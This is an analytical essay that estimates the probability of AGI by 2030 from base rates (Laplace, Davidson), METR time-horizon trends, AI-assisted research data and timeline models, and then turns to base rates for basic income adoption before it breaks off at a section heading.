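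Under Laplace's rule, the 70 failures cut the chance of success within four years from 80% to 5%. Under Davidson's, they cut it only from 1.3% to 1.1%. Decades of failed attempts are therefore a weak argument for a very low figure. A figure near 1% comes mostly from assuming, before counting any failures, that AGI would be very hard to build.

Davidson also had to decide how quickly failures should lower a person's estimate. He controlled this with the number of imagined successes. After 50 failures, an estimate that started at 1/100 would fall to 1/600 with a tenth of an imagined success, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. He thought the first drop far too big and the last far too small, and mostly used one imagined success.

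### Choosing the reference class

Davidson based the 1/300 on four reference classes. The table applies the figure from each class to the four years from 2027 to 2030, counting the 70 years since 1956 as failures.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI, 2027–2030 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.1%; 1.1%; 3.3% | Most informative |
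| Major technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Below 2.3%, or below 1.1% | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 2.0% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 1.6% | Least informative |

Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, his cautious estimate of the chance of success was much lower than the list alone would support.

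Estimates of AGI's yearly probability can be checked against other major technologies under development. Davidson assumed that scientists were pursuing about ten such technologies in 2020. If each had a high yearly chance of success, we should expect several world-changing inventions every decade. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing the work, made the same point, arguing that any prior that suits AGI should also suit mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age.

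Technologies that transform society resemble what economists call general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity. Davidson assumed that history contains only two changes on the scale of AGI. The chance of AGI in a given year must be lower than the chance that some change of that scale occurs, so the frequency of such changes sets only an upper limit. Also counting electricity and the computer would raise this limit, but it would mean comparing AGI with smaller events.

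The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least, which is a common problem with reference classes. Davidson's reviewers suggested several others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would probably give a much lower figure. They also suggested the time between the first idea for a technology and a working version, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. There is no rule for choosing the correct class. Davidson thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

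Earlier predictions of AGI are another possible reference class. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found the expert ones "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Expired predictions all failed for the same reason, that AGI had not arrived, and the 70 failed years already include that fact. Treating twenty of them as failed trials, which would give the next one a 1/22 chance under Laplace's rule, would therefore count the same evidence more than once. The record is more useful for judging new predictions. If experts also made confident predictions in decades when AGI was not close, a confident prediction today has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

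### When to start counting, and what to count

The start date should be the point after which failure to build AGI counts as evidence of its difficulty. Davidson considered 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and 2000, when a computer matching one estimate of the human brain's processing power first cost about $1 billion. He also considered 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work.

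| Start date | First-trial probability 1/2 | 1/100 | 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12.9% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 1956 | 5.3% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 1945 | 4.7% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 5000 BC, years weighted by technological progress | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 5000 BC, every year equal | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The bottom row gives a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AGI as 2026. Davidson corrected this by weighting each year by how fast technology was advancing, which turns the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 into 139 trials. After that correction, the start date changes the estimate a great deal under Laplace's rule but very little with a starting probability of 1/300.

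Years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year would get the same forecast as before. AI has grown faster, at 11% a year based on the number of published papers, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half ordinary ones. This raises the chance for 2027 to 2030 from 1% to about 2%.

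His last unit was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. He used image recognition to estimate how much research a given increase in computation was worth. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one standard test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total research effort had roughly doubled. He therefore counted five doublings of computation as one doubling of research, which makes each doubling of computation worth about 3.3 ordinary years.

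By that measure, the growth from $1 of computing in 1956 to the training of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 counts as about 193 ordinary years. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation behind the leading models grows four to five times a year. If that rate has held since 2020 and continues, the six years to 2026 add about 43 ordinary years and the next four add 29. The chance of AGI from 2027 to 2030 is then 29/564, or about 5%. This result depends heavily on the exchange rate between computing growth and ordinary years, which comes from a single test.

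Davidson's own forecasts gave the probability of AGI arriving between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036. He got 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with computation. The 15% includes some estimates based on the human brain and on evolution, which start counting much later than 1956. He then combined the three, gave a 10% weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that had given AGI a high probability of arriving by 2020. The result was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

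Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, uses the same model and gives about a 6% probability of AGI before 2030. That figure is out of date because it covers years that have passed without AGI. Davidson calculated that five more years without AGI, to the end of 2025, would lower his probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

### How much weight the base rate deserves

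Some critics reject the method. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a copy of the guide on the forum LessWrong, called the prior "useless", arguing that nobody can say what a "first trial" at AGI would be or why its chance of success should affect later ones. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion on the same forum, a participant objected that the trials are not independent, since technology improves and researchers build on the previous year's work.

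Davidson accepts that the trials are unrealistic but argues that this has little effect on the forecast. He tested a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. In the model, nobody knows how many achievements remain. A forecaster who is sure that three independent achievements are still missing should give a much lower probability. Davidson got only 0.8% for 2036 in that case, even with Laplace's optimistic first-trial probability of 1/2 for each achievement.

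A more serious disagreement is over how to use direct evidence of progress. One side would stay near the base rate because people have repeatedly misjudged how close AGI was, and a count of past years is harder to bend towards a preferred answer than a theory of how AI will develop. The other side argues that AGI has no precedent, so comparisons with old technologies are of little use, and that researchers can now measure what AI systems do. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, finds none of the forecasts it covers especially reliable, and its author prefers to reason from the causes of AI progress.

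By Davidson's test, a base rate is of little use when people can measure both how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. Forecasters don't need Laplace's rule to predict when a chip will reach a given number of transistors, because the count has risen steadily for decades and the target is on the same scale. AI has similar trends, such as the growing length of the tasks that systems can complete, but it is unclear whether AGI is a point on any of those scales. Forecasters who believe it is, and know roughly where, can nearly ignore the base rate, while those who think a system could complete month-long software projects and still fall well short of AGI should keep giving it weight.

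*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, contrasts Davidson's method with a 2020 forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who modelled how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated a 15% chance by 2036, with a median of 2052. The two approaches were fairly close in 2021, since moving from Davidson's 8% to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of only 2. Davidson expected the evidence he had left out to lower his near-term figures, because the AI systems of the time were so far from AGI. Trend data since then mostly support raising them.

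### How strong the evidence has to be

Whichever side of that dispute a forecaster takes, the base rate sets the starting odds in Bayes' rule, and so determines how strong the later evidence must be to justify a given probability. Laplace's 5% corresponds to odds of 4 to 71, so reaching even odds requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 71/4, or about 18. Davidson's central first-trial probability gives odds of 4 to 369, which require a ratio of about 92.

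| Starting chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Ratio needed for 20% | For 50% | For 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% (Laplace, or roughly Davidson's method with computation) | 4.4 | 18 | 71 |
| 2.1% (Davidson, research effort) | 12 | 48 | 190 |
| 1.1% (Davidson, calendar years) | 23 | 92 | 370 |

A ratio of 18 means, for example, that today's evidence would appear in 90% of the worlds where AGI arrives by 2030 and in only 5% of those where it doesn't. For a ratio of 92, those figures could be 92% and 1%. The starting probability matters less as the evidence gets stronger. With a ratio of 1,000, a forecaster who starts at 1.1% ends at 92%, and one who starts at 5.3% ends at 98%.

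The evidence must also be new. A forecaster who used computation as the trial has already counted its rapid growth and cannot use that growth again to raise the 5%. The decades without AGI since 1956 cannot be counted again either, because every figure in the table already includes them.

These ratios can be used to compare published forecasts. The 51% probability that the Metaculus "general" question implies for the end of 2030 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio between 18 and 96, depending on the starting point. The LEAP experts' forecast of roughly 7% requires a ratio between 1.3 and 7.

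## Evidence for and against AGI by 2030

Moving a forecast from a 5% base rate to even odds takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 18. The best evidence for a high probability is the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, along with signs that AI is speeding up AI research. The best evidence against it is how badly the same systems still do on ordinary office work. The likelihood ratios given here are judgements, because nobody can measure them. They use LEAP's demanding definition of AGI and a deadline of the end of 2030.

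### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the nonprofit evaluation group updates as it tests new models, sets out the method:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the length of each task.
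2. A model attempts every task six times.
3. Analysts fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

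In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

A forecaster can extend that trend to a full work-year of 2,000 hours:

2,000 ÷ 27 ≈ 74, which is about 6.2 doublings

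If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the doublings take about 22 months in total and end in late 2028. If each takes 7 months, close to the pace before 2024, they take about 43 months and end in mid-2030.

| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 | About 180 work-years |
| 5 months | December 2027 | June 2029 | About 13 work-years |
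| 7 months | June 2028 | July 2030 | About 1.8 work-years |

No one could check the top right figure, because no one can time a person on a 180-year task. These dates depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the work-year date by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one.

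The extrapolation depends on long tasks, which are the hardest to measure. The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed to one model whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The harder tasks in the November update were meant to improve these measurements, but timing people on work that takes most of a week will always be expensive and rarely done.

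In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in horizons took little improvement in ability, which is a reason to trust the trend on longer tasks more than the whole history.

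A model with a work-year horizon would not necessarily be AGI. METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, the human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee would get far more done in eight hours. Second, the tasks come almost entirely from software and security. Third, computers can score the tasks automatically, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can grade. The horizon also requires success only half the time, and few employers would hand over a year-long project at those odds.

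If AGI is four years away, rapid growth in horizons today is close to certain, say 90%. The chance of seeing such growth seems to be about 30% if AI will instead become superb at checkable software tasks but stall elsewhere. These estimates give a likelihood ratio of 3, so the trend should triple a forecaster's odds of AGI by 2030. Someone who thinks coding skill transfers easily to other office work would use a higher ratio, because they would consider this trend less likely without AGI.

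### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is a form of office work, so an AI that does it well could speed up the development of later systems. Extrapolating from past progress would then underestimate future progress.

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave estimated success rates for research tasks that agents completed unaided:

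| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished often needs substantial correction by a person. Humans also still choose what to work on.

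Those four success rates give a rough time horizon for real research work, if the middle of each range, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, stands for its task length. In October the odds of success were 0.85 at the shorter length and 0.54 at the longer, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by 0.63. At that rate, the odds reach 1, a 50% chance of success, at about 2.2 hours. The same steps for March give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon grew by about 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one doubling every five months.

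A work-year is 9.8 doublings from 2.2 hours. At five months each, those doublings would take about 49 months and end in November 2030, a few weeks before the end of the year. The estimate is fragile because it uses only four numbers from one company, and because researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the growth. It is still a better guide to AGI than the 27-hour figure because it comes from work that people wanted done.

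Evidence of faster progress overall comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks working with internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their main reasons. A combined index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they attributed most of the speed-up to AI. They saw no bottleneck that would stop further gains within 12 months, but their view of the bottlenecks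 had changed several times during the study.

Staff gave much larger figures for themselves. Those who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is hard to square with a doubling of overall progress until one asks what the rest of the work consists of. A reader's comment on a post by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa gives the logic. If half of the original work is something other than coding, and coding cannot substitute for it, then even infinitely fast coding can at most double the output. The general formula, for a share c of the work that becomes s times faster, is:

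overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − c) + c ÷ s)

If AI does half of research (c = 0.5) 12 times faster (s = 12), research overall speeds up by a factor of 1.85. If it does 90% of research (c = 0.9) at the same speed, the factor is 5.7. AGI by 2030 therefore depends mainly on how much of research AI takes over, because making it still faster at the part it already does adds little.

A small experiment gives some support from outside the companies' own surveys. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and a computer could score the results, which is the kind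 of task models do best.

There are good reasons to discount the Anthropic finding. The company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much", and other critics doubt that a group can act as a check on a company if it needs the company's permission to investigate. The speed-up may also have other causes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to spending and other inputs.

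However, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and its staff had not expected to find a large speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research by July, earlier than the company had judged.

A finding like this would appear in perhaps 60% of the worlds where AGI arrives by 2030 and 20% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 3. These percentages already assume the rapid growth in time horizons, which makes AI-assisted research more likely whether or not AGI arrives by 2030. Treating the two pieces of evidence as independent would count part of the same progress twice.

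### Compute, money, power and chips

Published forecasts of AGI assume that the field's inputs will keep growing. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computation behind leading models grows four to five times a year. At that rate, it would increase another 256-fold to 625-fold over four years, and someone would have to pay for that growth.

So far, customers have helped. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the early part of 2026. These rates can't all last until 2030:

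| Yearly growth | Total growth over four years |
|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 105-fold |
| 4.7-fold | 488-fold |
| 8-fold | 4,096-fold |

The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year. The frontier companies' revenue has already passed $30 billion, and a 4,096-fold increase from even $30 billion would exceed the output of the whole economy. Growth at the 2026 rate must therefore slow before 2030 unless AI also makes the whole economy much larger, which is the event being forecast. Growth at the 2024 rate is conceivable, but it would make AI one of the largest industries in the world.

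Investment also takes time to produce computing power. Chip factories, power plants and large grid connections can take years to plan and build, so companies will have to order much of the capacity for 2029 and 2030 within the next year or two. If investors lose confidence in that period, it would affect training later, when it would be too late to recover before the 2030 deadline.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expect AGI early, also expect this kind of slowdown. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they predict slower growth in training compute and the number of human researchers, and so slower progress, before accounting for any help from AI. Their case for AGI by 2030 therefore depends on automated research arriving before these inputs run short. Automated research could make up for the shortage, but if it arrives two years late, the same bottlenecks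 could delay AGI well into the 2030s.

Past growth in inputs justifies a ratio of up to about 5 for a forecaster who starts at 1.1%, the probability based on calendar years. It does not justify raising the 5% starting probability, which already accounts for that growth.

### Timeline models

Timeline models use evidence like this to estimate when AGI will arrive. The most cited is the AI Futures Project's, which combines training compute and better algorithms into a quantity called effective compute. The model assumes that AI reaches certain milestones at certain levels of effective compute, and that each milestone speeds up the research that increases effective compute further.

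The first milestone is an Automated Coder, reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The last is the group's Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is close to the strict definition of AGI.

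The forecast depends on how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe three ways to estimate this. The original method uses time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, and forecasters disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. The second method, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes engineers work. They estimate how long the uplift minus one takes to double and extend the trend, so an uplift of 1.5 would go to 2, then 3, then 5. The third method uses revenue.

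Such choices affect the forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and had cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. The second change, which he made because a new model had impressed him, shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

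METR's Anthropic report then moved the whole group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their methods give these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
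| Extend Anthropic's share of automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point of benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they share most of their inputs, especially the Anthropic data. An error in those inputs would move every date in the same direction.

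The model's record is also a reason for caution. Less than three months before the update, even its most aggressive version put the probability of a 1.7 speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. The group could not determine whether progress was much faster than the model allowed or the estimate of 1.7 is too high. The second is quite possible, given the range of 1.3 to 3 around METR's overall figure. A forecaster should therefore move part of the way toward the higher estimate.

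Others who start from the same kind of evidence predict later dates. In February 2026, before the Anthropic report, Thomas Kwa published a simpler version of the model on METR's site, with only eight parameters, and it put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. thezvi, who mostly agrees with the group's shorter timelines, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

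A forecaster who has already counted the evidence behind a timeline model should give the model itself a likelihood ratio of 1. The model is still useful for finding out which assumption its forecast date depends on.

### The sceptics' best argument

Naam argues that AI's time horizons on tests are a poor guide to its performance on real work, and that the gap between the two is growing. This is a better argument for scepticism than the familiar one that AI still makes silly mistakes.

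He compares the two at 80% success. In data from inside the companies, AI reaches that rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. The rough curve fitted above to OpenAI's October figures also gives about 16 minutes. Horizon estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's. The AI Futures Project's original scenario overshoots by more than 100 times.

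Other evidence fits his view. The research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its benchmark index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

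A plausible cause is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets a reward for success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to see that a choice was good.

The reply is that exponential growth closes large gaps quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at 3.6 months each. On that view, Naam is describing a short delay.

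This reply works only if horizons on real work double as fast as horizons on tests. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizons grew far more slowly between June and October than test results would suggest. The rough estimate for March to October implies faster growth, with a doubling time of five months, but that is still slower than the 3.6 months on tests. At those rates, test horizons grow about tenfold a year and real-work horizons about fivefold, so the ratio between them roughly doubles every year.

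The forecast also depends on the required success rate. If the horizon doubles every five months, OpenAI's 50% horizon reaches a work-year in late 2030. Its 80% horizon, starting from 16 minutes, needs almost 13 doublings and gets there in early 2032. If employers need 80% reliability, the strict definition would therefore not be met by the deadline on current trends, even before allowing for occupations outside software. Meeting it in time would require AI-assisted research to speed up progress.

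The best argument against AGI by 2030 is therefore slower growth on real work, which the next few rounds of company data will test. Today's failures alone are weaker evidence, because an AI four years short of AGI would probably fail Epoch's employee standard too. Together, a failing grade now, a lack of judgement and slower growth on real work might appear in half of the worlds where AGI arrives by 2030 and in 85% of the worlds where it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of about 0.6.

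### Robots, the economy and deliberate pauses

Time horizons are measured only on computer tasks, so they give no information about physical skill. This doesn't matter for LEAP's definition, but it matters a great deal for the Metaculus "general" question, which includes a model-car test, and for any definition that covers the work of builders, nurses or cooks. Forecasters should assign these a lower probability, because robots have to get much of their practice in the physical world, in real time.

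AI has had only small effects so far on total employment and output, which is weak evidence against AGI by 2030. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and an AI that does 46% of a set of tasks still leaves a person in charge of all of them. Large effects may come only when AI can do the last few tasks in a job. Small effects today are nearly certain if AGI does not arrive by 2030 and perhaps 90% likely if it does, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.9. If output and employment still look ordinary at the end of 2028, the ratio will be much lower.

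Governments or companies could also choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for all leading developers to do so voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, as The Indian Express reported. Anyone who borrows the AI Futures Project's dates, which leave this possibility out, has to add it back. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a serious slowdown has a 30% chance:

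0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%

A pause of a few months would hardly change the probability of AGI by 2030, though it could matter for a 2027 forecast. Only a long pause, or one that stops data centre construction, would lower the 2030 probability by many percentage points.

### Putting the ratios together

The table shows cautious, central and generous combinations of the ratios for the strict definition. Each column starts from 5.3%.

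| Evidence | Cautious | Central | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI-assisted research | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Results on real work | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Small economic effects | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Combined ratio | 1.2 | 4.9 | 22 |
| AGI by the end of 2030, without a long pause | 6% | 21% | 55% |

None of the individual ratios in the cautious and generous columns is extreme, but the results differ by a factor of nine because small disagreements about each kind of evidence multiply. The cautious column gives a probability close to the 7% that the LEAP experts' answers imply. Reaching 80% from the same starting probability requires a combined ratio of about 71, which means believing that the full evidence on AI-assisted research is far stronger than the public part.

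The required beliefs also depend on the definition of AGI. In the final table, the weak definition is a single system that passes a fixed set of tests, as in the Metaculus "weakly general" question. The middle definition is a commercially available system that matches a typical professional on most non-physical tasks, and the strict definition is LEAP's. "Real-work horizon" means the length of the ordinary company tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, which was about 2.2 hours at OpenAI in October 2026.

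| Probability by the end of 2030 | Weak: passes a set of tests | Middle: matches a typical professional | Strict: beats the best tenth in every non-physical occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Judges will almost certainly refuse any substitute for the discontinued chatbot contest, or nobody will run one system through every test | The real-work horizon doubles only every 10 months and reaches about a week and a half of work | AI speeds up research, but compute and human judgement soon limit the gains, and many occupations keep tasks that AI does poorly |
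| 30% | A good enough system exists or soon will, but developers have little reason to prove it on these particular tests | The horizon doubles every 7 months and reaches about two months of work, while other occupations lag behind software | The horizon reaches a work-year by about 2029 because AI-assisted research speeds it up, and skill then has a fair chance of spreading to every office job in time |
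| 50% | A formal demonstration, or a vote of the judges, is as likely as not | The horizon keeps doubling every 5 months and reaches a work-year, and other office work follows within about a year | A superhuman AI researcher arrives by 2028 and closes most remaining gaps within two years, at no more than five times human cost, with no long pause |
| 80% | Today's best systems can pass each test or nearly so, and four years is ample time for someone to show it | The horizon doubles every 4 months or faster, reliability rises with it, and inputs keep growing | A superhuman AI researcher is very likely by early 2028, its gains spread quickly beyond software, no government or company imposes a long pause, and LEAP's panel agrees promptly that AGI exists |

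## Evidence for and against basic income adoption

Unlike AGI, basic income has a few past cases that a forecaster can use to estimate a base rate. There are so few that small choices about what to count change the estimate. For Metaculus's question on whether the United States, the United Kingdom, China or any EU country will enact a basic income before 2030, the base rate can be 2% or 11%.

### The adoptions so far

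Two countries have adopted a basic income by BIEN's definition. Mongolia stopped paying in 2012, and the Marshall Islands began its scheme, ENRA, in November 2025. The Ukrainian financial site Мінфін reports in *Маршаллові Острови запровадили безумовний базовий дохід* (2026) that about 33,000 citizens registered for the first payment and that the government expected nearly 40,000 recipients for the next, out of a population of about 43,000. The finance minister, David Paul, plans to run the scheme for twenty years, according to BTC-ECHO's *Weltweit einmalig*.

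ENRA costs about $30 million a year, paid from a trust fund created under agreements with the United States. The fund held about $1.77 billion in July 2026, and the government may withdraw up to 4% of its three-year average each year. At that size the limit is roughly $70 million, and ENRA uses a little under half of it. The International Monetary Fund has warned about inflation and the budget, and advised the government to consider eventually moving to targeted aid.

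The scheme was a response to population loss and food shortages, not automation. The population fell from 53,158 in 2011 to 42,418 in 2021, mostly through emigration, according to *Beyond Cash*, an article by Nematova and Ryu for the UN Development Programme. A third of households had reported running out of food.

Every national basic income so far has also had a special source of money, such as Mongolia's mining revenue or the Marshall Islands' fund. Most of the countries on Metaculus's list would have to pay for one out of ordinary taxes, which no government has done.

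### Two base rates

Metaculus's list covers 30 countries: the 27 members of the EU and the other three. None of them has adopted a basic income in the past 25 years, which makes 750 country-years without a case. Three years remain before 2030, or 90 more country-years. Laplace's rule then gives:

90 ÷ (750 + 90 + 1) = 90/841, or about 11%

The second base rate uses every country in the world. About 195 countries over 25 years make roughly 4,900 country-years. If the Marshall Islands is the only case, the rule gives a chance of 2/4,900 for each country-year, and 90 of those add up to about 4%. That figure depends on which programs count:

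| What counts as an adoption | Cases since 2001 | Chance for the 30 countries before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that cover basic living costs | None | 1.8% |
| A long-term national scheme of any size | Marshall Islands | 3.7% |
| Anything that met BIEN's tests while it lasted | Marshall Islands, Mongolia | 5.5% |
| The same, plus payments to households | Marshall Islands, Mongolia, Iran | 7.3% |

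Laplace's rule gives the 30 countries a higher figure than the whole world, even though they have no cases and the world has one, because the rule starts with one imagined success, and 750 failures dilute it much less than 4,900 do. The shorter record also rules out little. If the true rate were one adoption in every 250 country-years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 750 and about a 30% chance of at least one in the next 90. The worldwide count is better evidence of how rare adoption is, although it comes from countries with little in common with Germany or the United States. A forecaster could reasonably start near 4% and treat 11% as the high end.

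Both calculations wrongly treat country-years as independent trials. France had much the same constitution, tax system and parties in 2025 as in 2024, so the second year added little information. Countries also copy each other and suffer the same shocks.

Dependence between countries hardly changes the first base rate. If all 30 countries moved in perfect step, there would be only 25 past trials and 3 future ones, and the rule would give 3/29, or about 10%. The record would be far weaker evidence, though, and one new development could make it useless. Dependence lowers the second base rate. If countries adopted in waves of three, the average rate per country would stay the same, but the chance that at least one country adopts would fall to about a third of its previous value, or a little over 1%.

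### The published forecasts

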